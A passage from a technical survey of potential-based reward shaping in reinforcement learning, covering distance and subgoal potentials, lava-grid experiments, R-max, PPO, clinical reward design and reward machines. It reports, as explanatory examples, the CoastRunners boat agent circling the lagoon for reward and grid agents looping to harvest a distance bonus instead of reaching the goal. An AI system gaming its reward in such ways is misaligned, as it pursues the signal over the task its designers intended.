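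A wrong success probability makes the shaping too weak or too strong. If a move covered only 0.4 cells on average, dividing by 0.8 would give the same weak hint as 0.5Φ₀ gives above. If we instead assumed 0.4 when the true value was 0.8, an attempt to approach the goal would earn +1 on average. This potential is too pessimistic. It makes every state look twice as far from the goal as it is, so even mediocre progress beats the estimate. An agent that earns a positive reward from the first action it tries has little reason to try the others.

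The distance must also account for everything in the state that affects how soon the agent arrives. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) tested a potential based on straight-line distance in PinBall, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a target. This distance leaves out the ball's velocity, so a ball next to the target has the same potential whether it is rolling towards the target or speeding away.

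### The order and cost of subgoals

A second grid world in the 1999 paper has four numbered flags, which the agent must collect in order before going to the goal. The state includes the number of flags collected so far. The first potential for this task was

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) t

where n is the number of subgoals achieved and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. Counting the last stretch to the goal, the task has five legs, and the formula treats them as equally long. After n flags, somewhere between 4 − n and 5 − n legs remain, and subtracting 0.5 takes the middle of that range.

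With t = 50, the potential is −45 at the start and −35, −25, −15 and −5 after each successive flag. Collecting a flag therefore earns a shaping reward of 10, and moves between flags earn none. The agent still has to find each flag by itself, but the first time it reaches one, the Q-value of the move that got it there rises immediately, before value updates have propagated back from the goal. According to the curves in Klassen's slides, this rough potential sped up learning, and a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁, sped it up more.

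If the legs are unequal, the formula gives the wrong value for collecting a flag. Suppose the first flag is 2 steps away, the second is another 18, and the other three legs take 10 steps each. After the first flag, 48 steps remain, but the potential implies 35. The agent therefore starts out greatly overvaluing having collected the first flag, and has to correct this from experience. Getting the order wrong is worse, because a potential that rose for reaching flag 3 before flag 2 would draw the agent to a flag that doesn't count yet.

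Designers can also use subgoals without knowing their order or how long each takes. For tasks from the MiniGrid collection, *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) used the number of open doors and the number of objects the agent had picked up at least once as potentials. These suit tasks where the doors lead somewhere useful and the objects include the keys, but the first would also encourage the agent to open doors that lead nowhere useful.

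### Subgoals supplied by people

People who can't write down a value function or steer a robot arm may still be able to name the steps of a task. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether those steps are enough to build a useful potential. Ten people, half of them computer science students, each marked two subgoals on a map for two navigation tasks. One was a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a third of moves fail, and the other was a pinball task with obstacles. In a third task, a robot arm picks up an object and moves it to a target. Five people with no computing background watched a video of the arm failing, then wrote down how to do the task correctly, as if teaching a child.

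The potential was η times the number of subgoals the agent had achieved in order, where η is a constant. It did not drop when the agent left a subgoal, so it depended on the agent's history as well as its current position. This does not change which action is best, because the current count does not depend on the agent's next action.

Okudo and Yamada compared this with random subgoals, with no shaping, and with a simpler potential that equals η at a subgoal and 0 everywhere else. The table gives the average number of episodes the agents needed to finish in under 50 steps in the four rooms and under 1,000 steps in pinball. For the robot arm, it gives the number of training epochs needed to reach a 60% success rate.

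| Task | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Potential only at the subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Pinball | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

People's subgoals gave the best average in all three tasks, but some of the differences were not statistically significant. In pinball, both people's and random subgoals were significantly better than no shaping, but the two did not differ significantly. In the four rooms, neither was significantly better than no shaping. For the robot arm, people's subgoals were significantly better than random ones at the 60% level, but not significantly better than no shaping.

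Okudo and Yamada attribute the good results with random subgoals to how easy it is to pick a useful state by chance. Human knowledge therefore helps most where useful states are rare. In the four rooms, about 65% of the randomly chosen states were on an optimal path, compared with about 20% in pinball and none for the robot arm. All five people, by contrast, gave the same two subgoals for the arm, reaching a position from which it can grasp the object and then grasping it.

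The simpler potential did badly in the four rooms because the agent loses the reward for reaching a subgoal as soon as it moves on. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it gains 0.0099 on arrival and loses 0.01 on leaving, even when it leaves towards the goal. The potential should also be high everywhere beyond a subgoal, which is easy for a designer to miss when thinking of subgoals as places with a high potential.

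The method's guarantee has a small gap because the published algorithm doesn't reset the potential to zero at the goal. An agent that has passed more subgoals therefore ends with a slightly higher return. In the four rooms this is harmless, since the extra return from one subgoal doesn't quite offset the return lost by taking one more step, but a larger η could change the optimal route.

### Obstacles, hazards and the ends of episodes

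Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the 1999 grids had no walls, so the Manhattan distance was also the length of the shortest path. Suppose instead that the goal is 2 cells away on the far side of a wall, and the only gap is 10 cells to the side. The shortest path takes 22 steps, but Φ is based on 2. To get to the gap, the agent has to take ten steps in a row that each lower its potential. It gets all of this back on the other side of the wall, but until it has been there, the shaping rewards keep it where it is. (Whether a potential based on the true path is worth the trouble is a matter for experiment.)

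Hazards that end the episode are harder to build into a potential. Every terminal state must have a potential of zero, so a designer cannot give lava a very low one. If all other potentials are negative, as they are when the potential is minus the distance to the goal, stepping into lava earns a positive shaping reward. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid world, a line of lava with one gap separates the start from the goal, and the potential is −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal it is −0.5, so a step into the lava from there earns +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12.

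This doesn't change the optimal policy. The shaping rewards of an episode add up to the same discounted total whether it ends in the lava or at the goal, and only the goal has a base reward. But the agent has no experience of that reward until it first reaches the goal. Early in training, agents with the straight-line potential died in the lava more than twice as often as agents without shaping. The obvious fix is to lower the potential of the cells next to the lava, but this may also discourage the agent from using the gap, which is in the same row as the lava and is the only way through.

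### The size of the base reward

The 1999 estimates count in steps, which works because each step costs exactly 1 point. If each step cost 0.01 and the goal gave a reward of 1, Φ₀ would be about a hundred times too strong. Grześ and Kudenko (2009), in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version with the rewards written in:

Φ(s) = r_step × d(s) / ρ + r_goal

Here d(s) is the straight-line distance to the goal, ρ is the probability that a move succeeds, r_step is the (negative) reward for each step, and r_goal is the reward for reaching the goal. With a step reward of −0.01, a goal reward of 1 and ρ = 0.8, a state 20 cells from the goal has a potential of −0.01 × 20 / 0.8 + 1 = 0.75.

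A potential that is too small relative to the base reward has little effect. In PinBall, shaping with the unscaled straight-line distance made no significant difference. A potential that is too large can do harm, as Okudo and Yamada found with η = 1 in the four rooms, where the goal was worth 1. The best value of η they tried was 0.01 in the four rooms and 100 in PinBall, where the goal was worth 10,000. Both values are a hundredth of the goal reward, but two tasks and a coarse search are weak evidence for a general rule. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, note that finding the right scale by experiment requires additional training, which shaping is meant to reduce.

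### Optimistic potentials in R-max

Q-learning can recover from an estimate that is too high or too low. The direction of the error seemed to matter more for R-max, which builds a model and assumes the best about actions it hasn't tried enough. R-max counts how often it has taken each action in each state. Once a count reaches a set number m, it replaces its optimistic assumption about that action with the observed results and makes a new plan. Waiting for m trials gives R-max a polynomial bound, which standard Q-learning lacks, on the number of steps on which it acts clearly worse than optimally.

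Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008) adapted shaping to model-based learners in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They require that Φ(s) ≥ V*(s) in every state, and call a potential that meets this condition *admissible*. The term comes from search algorithms, where an admissible estimate never overstates the remaining cost.

A designer can get an admissible potential by computing values under the *free space assumption*, which Grześ and Kudenko describe. It assumes that there are no walls and that every action has its intended effect. Walls and failed moves can only lower the true value, so a value computed this way is never too low. In their maze, where moves slip sideways 20% of the time, R-max with the formula above did significantly better than R-max without shaping. Having the agent improve its potential as it learned about the maze helped further.

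But Grześ showed that potentials in unknown states need only be non-negative for R-max, because its plans stop there and the potentials along the way cancel. Suppose γ = 0.9, R-max assigns every unknown state a value of 10, and two unknown states are each 3 steps away, with potentials of 2 and 1. If we leave out the constant Φ(s₀) and assume no rewards on the way, R-max values the two routes at 0.729 × 12 = 8.7 and 0.729 × 11 = 8.0, so it explores the first state first. If the true value of both states is 6, neither potential is admissible, but R-max still explores both before taking a known route worth 7. If an unknown state's potential were −2, its route would be valued at only 0.729 × 8 = 5.8, and R-max would stay with the known route even though the unknown state might have been worth 10.

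The designer therefore only has to rank the unknown states by how promising they look. If the potential is something like minus the distance, the designer must first add a constant so that it isn't negative. The constant is not added in known terminal states, where the potential stays at zero.

A more accurate estimate may still help, depending on the algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* compares bounds on learning time for R-max and for Delayed Q-learning, a Q-learning variant that waits for several samples before each update. The bound for Delayed Q-learning shrinks as an admissible estimate gets closer to V*, with the excess summed over all states and actions. If the estimate is only slightly too high everywhere and the true values are large, this bound improves greatly, while the one for R-max stays about the same. These are worst-case bounds, so they don't show which algorithm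 gains more in practice.

### When the base reward is wrong

All of this knowledge concerns how to reach the outcome that the base reward favours. Potential-based shaping can't correct a flawed base reward, because it preserves that reward's optimal policies, including bad ones. In the CoastRunners boat race, circling the lagoon earned more reward than finishing the course. A correct potential function would not have changed that, and might have helped the agent learn to circle sooner.

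Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, gave up strict policy invariance for this reason. They trained agents on hospital records to recommend treatment in intensive care, where the usual base reward is whether the patient survives. Survival is a poor guide to the quality of individual decisions, since a robust patient may survive bad treatment and a very ill one may die despite good treatment. An agent that cares only about survival may also learn to treat too aggressively. They therefore removed survival from the reward and used it only to check candidate reward functions. The reward for each hour of treatment is

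R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

where C(a) is a cost that rises with the intensity of the treatment a, and λ sets its weight. The potential Φ measures the patient's health. It adds up scores for how close selected vital signs and laboratory results are to healthy values, and gives less weight to old measurements, because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago says little about the patient now. The whole sum also shrinks with time, to discourage needlessly long stays.

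Language models choose the measurements, and clinicians check the choice. The models also write many candidate versions of the function. The program then selects a version by how well its total reward correlates with survival and stable organ function, with up-to-date measurements, and with improvement achieved with little treatment.

Using the potential difference as the reward, instead of adding it to another reward, changes the agent's objective. The intermediate potentials still cancel, so apart from treatment costs a patient's total is γᵀΦ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0), where T is the length of the record. If the final potential were zero, as policy invariance requires, all treatments would earn the same total before costs, and the best policy would be to treat as little as possible. The final potential, which a designer normally has to remove, is what gives the agent the task of getting the patient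 into good health by the end of the record. An error in the health score therefore changes the task, whereas in ordinary shaping it would only slow training.

Xu and colleagues kept the difference form because it rewards improvement rather than simply being in a good state. A reward of 1 for every hour with blood pressure in a certain range can teach an agent to keep a patient stable without helping them recover. When they removed the difference, the correlation with survival and organ function fell from 0.68 to 0.44 for sepsis and from 0.69 to 0.41 for mechanical ventilation.

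They tested the method on records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 receiving continuous dialysis. The scores below are estimates from the recorded treatments, because nobody can try such policies on patients just to compare them. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own decisions | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
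| Trained on survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on hourly health scores | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Trained with medR | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

medR has the highest score in each column, but the uncertainty intervals for medR and hourly health scores overlap for sepsis, and for dialysis those for medR and survival only are almost identical. The scoring is also open to doubt. It uses a reward function written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so a high score means that the policy does what that function favours, which may or may not save more patients. Xu and colleagues say that the method needs prospective validation and human oversight before any clinical use.

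## How the choice of potential changes learning

Potential-based shaping lowers the return of every complete run from the same starting state by the same amount, Φ(s₀). An agent that learned only by comparing complete returns would therefore learn exactly as it does without shaping. But most algorithms learn from much less than a complete run. Q-learning updates an entry in its value table after a single reward, and PPO relies mainly on sums over a short stretch of rewards. The potentials don't cancel over these stretches, so two potentials that leave the same policy optimal can affect training very differently. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount.

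PPO adds two complications. It trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each state, and it favours actions whose results beat the critic's estimate. If the critic has already learned the shaped values V − Φ, the potentials drop out of this comparison:

r + F + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Shaping can influence PPO only while the critic's estimates are still wrong. Many implementations also rescale the rewards during training, so a large shaping reward makes the base reward count for less.

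### Progress and the per-step term

Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets measures progress. The agent receives the remaining term at every step, even if it makes no progress. Since γ − 1 is negative, this term is a bonus when the potential is negative and a penalty when the potential is positive.

Suppose the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, with γ = 0.99. An agent that turns on the spot at the start earns 0.01 per action, which adds up to 3.24 if the time limit is 324 actions. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 actions earns 1 for its progress and only about 0.1 from the per-step term. With discounting, the idle agent still gains nothing, but the undiscounted amounts affect the rescaling of rewards, and a plot of total reward would make the idle agent appear to be doing better.

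Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the per-step term without changing progress. Each ordinary step then earns c(1 − γ) less, and the last step earns c less because the terminal potential stays at zero. With c = 1 in this example, staying in the state next to the goal loses nearly 0.01 per action, while stepping into the goal loses 1 point.

### Straight lines and shortest paths

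Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured these effects on two MiniGrid tasks. The agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and has to reach the opposite corner through the only gap in a line between them. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where touching it ends the episode without a reward. Each episode has a new map. Reaching the goal earns close to 1 for a quick arrival and less for a slow one. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells.

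Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the shortest path around walls and lava. Both potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the program computes them from the full map, but only during training. The researchers registered their main comparisons in advance and changed only the reward between conditions. They trained 160 agents for 3 million steps each, ten per condition. The scores below are success rates averaged over the course of training, so they reflect both how fast the agents learned and how good their final policies were.

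| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential performed significantly better than both the straight-line potential and no shaping, with either the 5 × 5 or the 7 × 7 view. The evidence was weakest for the comparison with no shaping at 7 × 7 (p = 0.0499), but much stronger for the same comparison at 5 × 5 (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential did not differ significantly from no shaping.

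The unshaped agents' main difficulty was finding the gap. They often died in the first 50,000 steps. Later, most of their failures were timeouts, and 88% of those timeouts ended on the near side of the lava. At 7 × 7, agents with the straight-line potential still timed out on the near side in 23% of their final episodes, compared with 6% for the shortest-path potential.

The two potentials agree along any shortest route from start to goal. Because the start and goal are in opposite corners, such a route always takes 12 moves, and each move also reduces the straight-line distance. The potentials disagree when the agent has gone past the gap and has to walk back, because walking back lowers the straight-line potential but raises the shortest-path one.

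Shaping could add little on SimpleCrossing, where unshaped agents already did well. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning significantly slower (p = 0.002). In their registered test, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found no evidence that shaping helped more when the agent saw less, though the intervals were wide. Such a benefit was plausible because the potential supplies information about the whole map. But a smaller view also makes V − Φ harder for the critic to estimate, because the visible patch may not reveal where the agent is.

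### Deaths in the lava

Policy invariance doesn't protect the agent during training, because a negative potential rewards stepping into lava. The straight-line distance from start to goal is √72, or about 8.5 cells. Halfway there, 4.24 cells from the goal, the shaping rewards work out as follows:

- into lava, where the potential is zero: 0.99 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5
- one cell closer to the goal: 0.99 × (−3.24 / 8.49) + 0.5 = 0.12

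Until the agent first reaches the goal, dying therefore looks about four times as good as the best available step.

The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

The bonus for dying can't be the only cause of these deaths. Halfway along the shortest path, stepping into lava also earns 0.5 and the best step earns only about 0.09, yet the shortest-path potential led to fewer deaths than the straight-line one. This is probably because it leads the agent to the gap, while the straight-line potential can keep it next to the lava.

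Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in cells next to lava. This did not change the learning speed and had no useful effect on the number of deaths (56.3%). The formula suggests that this is because moving next to the lava now gives about 0.12 less reward, but stepping into it from there gives 0.12 more, which cancels the penalty.

### The same distance as an ordinary bonus

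As a control, Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance and did not penalize increases, as the original reward for the Copenhagen bicycle did. None of the 20 agents learned either task. Their greedy policies went in loops in nearly every episode.

Moving back and forth between two cells takes six actions, because the agent must turn twice at each end. Each round trip earns up to 0.118, so repeating it forever is worth 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2. The trained agents found better loops, collecting 11.0 to 11.5 in a full episode. That is about 0.035 per action, or roughly 3.4 with discounting. Going directly to the goal earns less than 2, including the bonus. The bonus had therefore made looping better than finishing, so these agents were not merely stuck.

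### Shortest-path agents that looped

Three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential also failed on SimpleCrossing with the 5 × 5 view, timing out in almost every episode. The other seven reached success rates of at least 94%. The failed agents collected 2.5 to 2.8 points of undiscounted reward when they timed out and only 2.1 when they reached the goal, a difference the per-step bonus would produce.

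To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, which turned the per-step bonus into a penalty. Episodes that timed out now earned less than successful ones, but two of ten agents still never learned, and on average the agents did worse than without shaping. So the per-step term can't explain the loops by itself. The cause may be the critic's difficulty with a small view or the rescaling of rewards, neither of which they tested.

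The shift could also punish an agent for reaching the goal. In the last cell before the goal, the shifted potential is 1 − 1/12, so the final step has a shaping reward of about −0.92. The base reward on this grid falls below 0.92 if the agent takes more than 30 actions. An agent early in training that reached the goal by chance after 100 actions therefore received a negative total reward for the final step. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten agents still had training success rates below 5%.

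### Matching the potential to the starting values

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the scale and offset of a potential affect Q-learning. They looked at the first update of an entry, when all entries still have the same starting value Q₀. The new estimate is r + F + γQ₀, so the entry rises only if

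r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

If an action's estimated value rises, a greedy agent will repeat the action, and if it falls, the agent will try something else. A useful potential should therefore make the estimate rise after moves to better states and fall after moves to worse ones.

Even the ideal potential, V*, can fail this test. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the shaping reward in cell 0 is 0 for going right and about −0.07 for going left.

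| Starting value Q₀ | Threshold | Entry after going right | Entry after going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.1 | Rises | Rises |
| 0 | 0 | Stays the same | Falls |
| 1 | 0.1 | Falls | Falls |

With a starting value of −1, the robot repeats whichever action it tries first, while a starting value of 1 makes it try both. In Müller and Kudenko's 25 × 25 grid, agents that used V* as the potential converged quickly with a starting value of 0, but with −1 or 1 they had not converged after 100,000 steps.

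Multiplying the potential by a constant can't correct such a mismatch. The terminal potential is zero, so the final step into the goal raises its entry only if r_goal − Φ(s) exceeds the threshold. Any other ending should lower its entry, so r − Φ(s) must be below the threshold, where r is the reward for an ordinary step. Together these conditions give

r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q₀

With a goal reward of 1, no reward for other steps and a starting value of 0, the potential has to stay between 0 and 1. The original MiniGrid potentials, which range from −1 to 0, violate the lower bound, which is why stepping into lava earned a reward. The shifted potential violates the upper bound when the agent reaches the goal late.

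An offset works better for ordinary steps. Adding b / (γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential changes the reward for each such step by b. Müller and Kudenko choose

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

so that an entry rises exactly when the original F is positive. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is the same as starting an unshaped table at Φ(s) + r / (1 − γ). The second term is the return from receiving r forever, so the learner begins by assuming that it will never finish, apart from what the potential promises.

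The experiments used starting values of −1, 0 and 1 on a grid with γ = 0.95. With a reward only at the goal, only agents with the matching offset found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When every step gave −1, again only the matching offset led to the optimal policy, though not in every run. In this second case, the matching offset for a starting value of 0 lowers the non-terminal potentials by 20, which adds 1 point to each ordinary step. The last step of an episode earns an extra 20 points, even if the episode ends only because time has run out. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

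The potential in these grid tests was a perfect guide to the goal. Low starting values work well with such a potential because the agent can stop exploring as soon as it finds a good move. With a misleading potential, low starting values would make the agent stick to bad moves, so high starting values, which encourage it to try everything, would be safer.

The offset b also mattered for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. The potential was the car's speed, and every step gave a reward of −1. Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1, the predicted value, gave the best policies. In cart-pole, where every step gives a reward of +1, every tested b of zero or less worked better than no shaping, while positive values left agents with scores close to zero.

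One problem remains even with the right offset. If the potential is positive, a small improvement δ earns a positive shaping reward only when

δ > Φ(s) × (1 − γ) / γ

On a 25 × 25 grid whose potential Φ rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, each move toward the goal raises Φ by 1/48, or about 0.021. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, these moves earn a positive shaping reward only while Φ is below about 0.4, and they earn negative shaping rewards over the last 60% of the way. Müller and Kudenko's remedy is a potential that grows exponentially, such as 32^Φ. Each move toward the goal then multiplies the potential by about 1.07, which outweighs the discount everywhere on the grid.

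### A running robot

Robots that make many decisions per second face the same problem, since their state barely changes from one decision to the next. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a simulated humanoid to run, making 100 decisions per second. Shaping with the learner's γ of 0.99 made learning unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping reward only. This gives up policy invariance, but only slightly, since it is equivalent to shaping with 0.99 and adding a direct bonus of 0.01Φ(s′) at every step.

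The base reward encouraged agents to follow speed and turning commands and penalised faults such as jerky movements and falls. Jeon and colleagues added three hints, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-placed legs. They gave these either as direct rewards or as potentials, and trained ten agents in each condition. Agents with potentials learned only marginally faster and ended with slightly higher base rewards. The base reward was already informative at every step, which may be why shaping helped so little, as on SimpleCrossing.

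The larger benefit of potentials was that they made training more consistent and easier to tune. The variance between runs ended at 0.95 with potentials, against 1.91 with direct rewards and 2.03 without hints. Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance changed much less with potentials than with direct rewards, which, when heavily weighted, led the robot to satisfy the hint at the expense of running well. A direct reward for staying upright was especially harmful because a running body leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, robots with the direct reward kept their bodies at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the suggested height, while those with potentials settled at 0.639.

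This tolerance is expected from the theorem. Making a direct reward ten times larger changes which behaviour is best, but making a potential ten times larger leaves the best behaviour the same, or nearly so with this choice of γ, and changes only how the agent learns it. A larger potential can still disturb early learning.

### Laud's reward horizon

Laud explains the speed of learning by how far ahead an agent has to look. The *reward horizon* is the smallest number of steps, H, such that any action that looks nearly best from the rewards of the next H steps is also nearly best for the whole task. Without shaping, a robot in cell 0 of the corridor has to look ten steps ahead to see any difference between moving left and moving right. With V* as the potential, it has to look only one step ahead.

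Laud proved a bound on the learning time of an algorithm that works on one state at a time and looks only H steps ahead. The bound depends on the number of states within H steps and on how many states a good policy visits, but not on the size of the state space. The number of states within H steps can grow exponentially with H, but in an open grid it is at most 2H² + 2H + 1.

To see whether ordinary Q-learning behaves similarly, he built potentials with chosen horizons for a 100 × 100 grid. He divided the grid into bands as wide as the horizon, measured in moves. The potential had its true value V* where a band began and a lower, constant value in the rest of the band, so the agent had to cross the band before the shaping reward gave it useful information. Learning time rose with the horizon over almost the whole range. It was about 800,000 actions for a horizon of 12 and 3.5 million for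 a horizon of 34, or 4.4 times as many. This increase was less than the growth in the number of states within the horizon would suggest, since that number rises by a factor of 7.6. At the maximum horizon of 198, shaped agents learned hardly faster than unshaped ones.

The reward horizon also explains part of the MiniGrid results. When an agent has gone past the gap, the straight-line potential guides it correctly only after it has walked back, while the shortest-path potential does so at once. However, even the shortest-path potential doesn't shorten the horizon beside the lava. Stepping into lava immediately earns the agent all the shaping reward it would otherwise collect on the way to the goal, so dying looks better unless its lookahead reaches the goal. V* avoids this problem because it is positive, which penalizes the step into lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried their positive potential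 only on SimpleCrossing, so they did not test whether it would reduce these deaths.

### A limit from hitting costs

Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, find a much smaller limit on what shaping can do. They study tasks without discounting, in which the agent tries to maximise its average reward per step. Their example learner, UCRL2, tracks all the models that fit its experience so far and acts on the most optimistic one. They measure learning by *regret*, which is how much less reward the agent collects than an optimal policy would.

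The cost of a step is the highest possible reward minus the reward the agent receives. The *hitting cost* from one state to another is the lowest expected total cost of getting there, and κ is the largest hitting cost between any two states. With S states, A actions and T steps, UCRL2's regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

34 × max(1, κ) × S × √(AT log(T/δ))

Dai and Walter proved that potential-based shaping can change κ by at most a factor of two if κ is finite and the best average reward is below the maximum possible reward.

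Their two-state example shows why. The maximum reward is 1, and the agent always receives 0.89 in the first state and 0.90 in the second, so each step costs the shortfall of 0.11 or 0.10. An attempt to change states succeeds one time in twenty. Getting from the first state to the second therefore costs 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 on average, and getting back costs 20 × 0.10 = 2. Giving the second state a potential of 0.1 lowers the first cost to 2.1 and raises the other to 2.1. No potential can bring the larger cost below 2.1, because shaping leaves the round-trip cost at 4.2 and the larger cost must be at least half of that. Shaping comes close to halving κ only if the return trip originally had a cost near zero.

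A corresponding bound on the number of samples grows with κ², apart from logarithmic factors, so shaping can improve it by about a factor of four at most. Laud measured a larger difference just between horizons of 12 and 34. The two results are compatible because Laud's agents explored with an ε-greedy rule, while UCRL2 already explores systematically. Dai and Walter say that shaping might help more with other algorithms or with discounting. Their theorem also limits the improvement in an upper bound on regret, not the improvement in any particular task. And it requires the shaped rewards to stay within the original range, which a designer can't guarantee without knowing the task. In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai (2022) still describes reward shaping as poorly understood in formal terms.

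An algorithm that explores systematically can benefit more from a designer's knowledge by using it for more than extra reward. The algorithm in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) uses the shaping term to adjust its exploration bonuses and limit its value estimates. This lets it ignore large parts of the state space and makes its regret bound depend less on the number of states and the length of the task.

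*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) develops another measure for algorithms that explore more randomly and tests it on 155 deterministic games and grid worlds. The *effective horizon* is roughly the number of steps an agent must plan exhaustively before it can judge the rest by playing at random. In 104 of the tasks, one step was enough, in the sense that the action with the best average result under random play was always optimal. PPO solved 80 of those within 5 million training steps, but only 15 of the other 51. The effective horizon also predicted the effects of reward shaping, which the earlier bounds tested in the paper could not. But it can't explain every benefit of potential-based shaping. If the potential is zero whenever a run ends, shaping changes the result of every complete random run from a given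 state by the same amount, so the effective horizon stays the same.

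## Potentials built from plans, learned values and language models

Estimating distances, success probabilities and reward scales by hand takes work for every new task, and in many tasks these values are unknown. Several methods compute the potential from something easier to supply, such as a list of steps, the agent's experience or a sentence describing the goal. Policy invariance still holds if the shaping reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and the potential is zero where episodes end. Some recent systems for language models don't meet these conditions.

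### Progress through a symbolic plan

In *Plan-Based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Grześ and Kudenko let a planning program work out the subgoals. The designer describes the task in STRIPS, a planning language that lists what each high-level action requires and what it changes. "Open the door", for example, requires that the robot is at the door with the key, and its effect is that the door is open. The planner then finds a sequence of such actions that reaches the goal. The potential is

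Φ(s) = ω × (number of plan steps completed)

where ω is a constant. With ω = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, a robot that completes the first step by picking up the key earns 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Each move it then spends looking for the door costs 0.002.

If the robot strays from the plan, the potential stays at the value for the last step the robot reached. The potential therefore depends on the robot's history, as it does with the human-supplied subgoals in Okudo and Yamada's experiments. The guarantee still holds if the state includes the number of completed steps and the potential drops to zero at the end of the episode.

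The designer no longer has to order the subgoals, but still has to describe the actions and write the code that recognises each step in the robot's detailed state. The planner also doesn't account for distances unless the designer includes them, so the plan with the fewest actions may lead through the most distant room. Such a plan makes the shaping reward less helpful but doesn't change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, cite experiments in which even incomplete and partly incorrect plans sped up learning. They also list potentials that other researchers have built from temporal logic formulas and recorded demonstrations.

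### Reward machines

A plan is a single sequence of steps, but many tasks can be completed in several orders or can fail partway. A *reward machine* represents such a task as a small diagram. Its nodes are stages of the task, and its arrows show which events move the agent from one stage to another and the reward for each move.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office while avoiding certain cells. The task's stages are "no coffee", "has coffee", "done" and "failed". Entering the office earns 1 only if the robot has coffee, so its position alone doesn't determine the reward. Adding the current stage to the state makes the task an ordinary Markov decision process.

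The diagram also provides a potential without further tuning:

Φ(u) = (number of stages) − (fewest arrows from u to "done")

This formula is sensitive to how the designer draws the machine. In the coffee example, one arrow leads directly from "no coffee" to "done", in case a cell contains both the coffee machine and the office. "No coffee" and "has coffee" are therefore both one arrow from "done", and both have a potential of 4 − 1 = 3. At γ = 0.9, fetching the coffee earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, the same as a move that achieves nothing. The direct arrow thus removes the hint for the most important intermediate step, even if no cell on the robot's map contains both the coffee machine and the office.

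The formula also gives "done" a potential of 4 instead of 0, and "failed" a very low one. A run that finishes after N steps therefore keeps an extra 4γᴺ, and a failed run keeps an extra penalty. This changes how the agent weighs speed against the risk of failure, so strict policy invariance doesn't hold. Setting both potentials to zero when the episode ends would restore it.

### Reward machines with unreliable sensors

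An agent with imperfect sensors can't be sure which stage it has reached. Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, gives the agent a probability for each stage, together called a *belief*, and updates it after every move.

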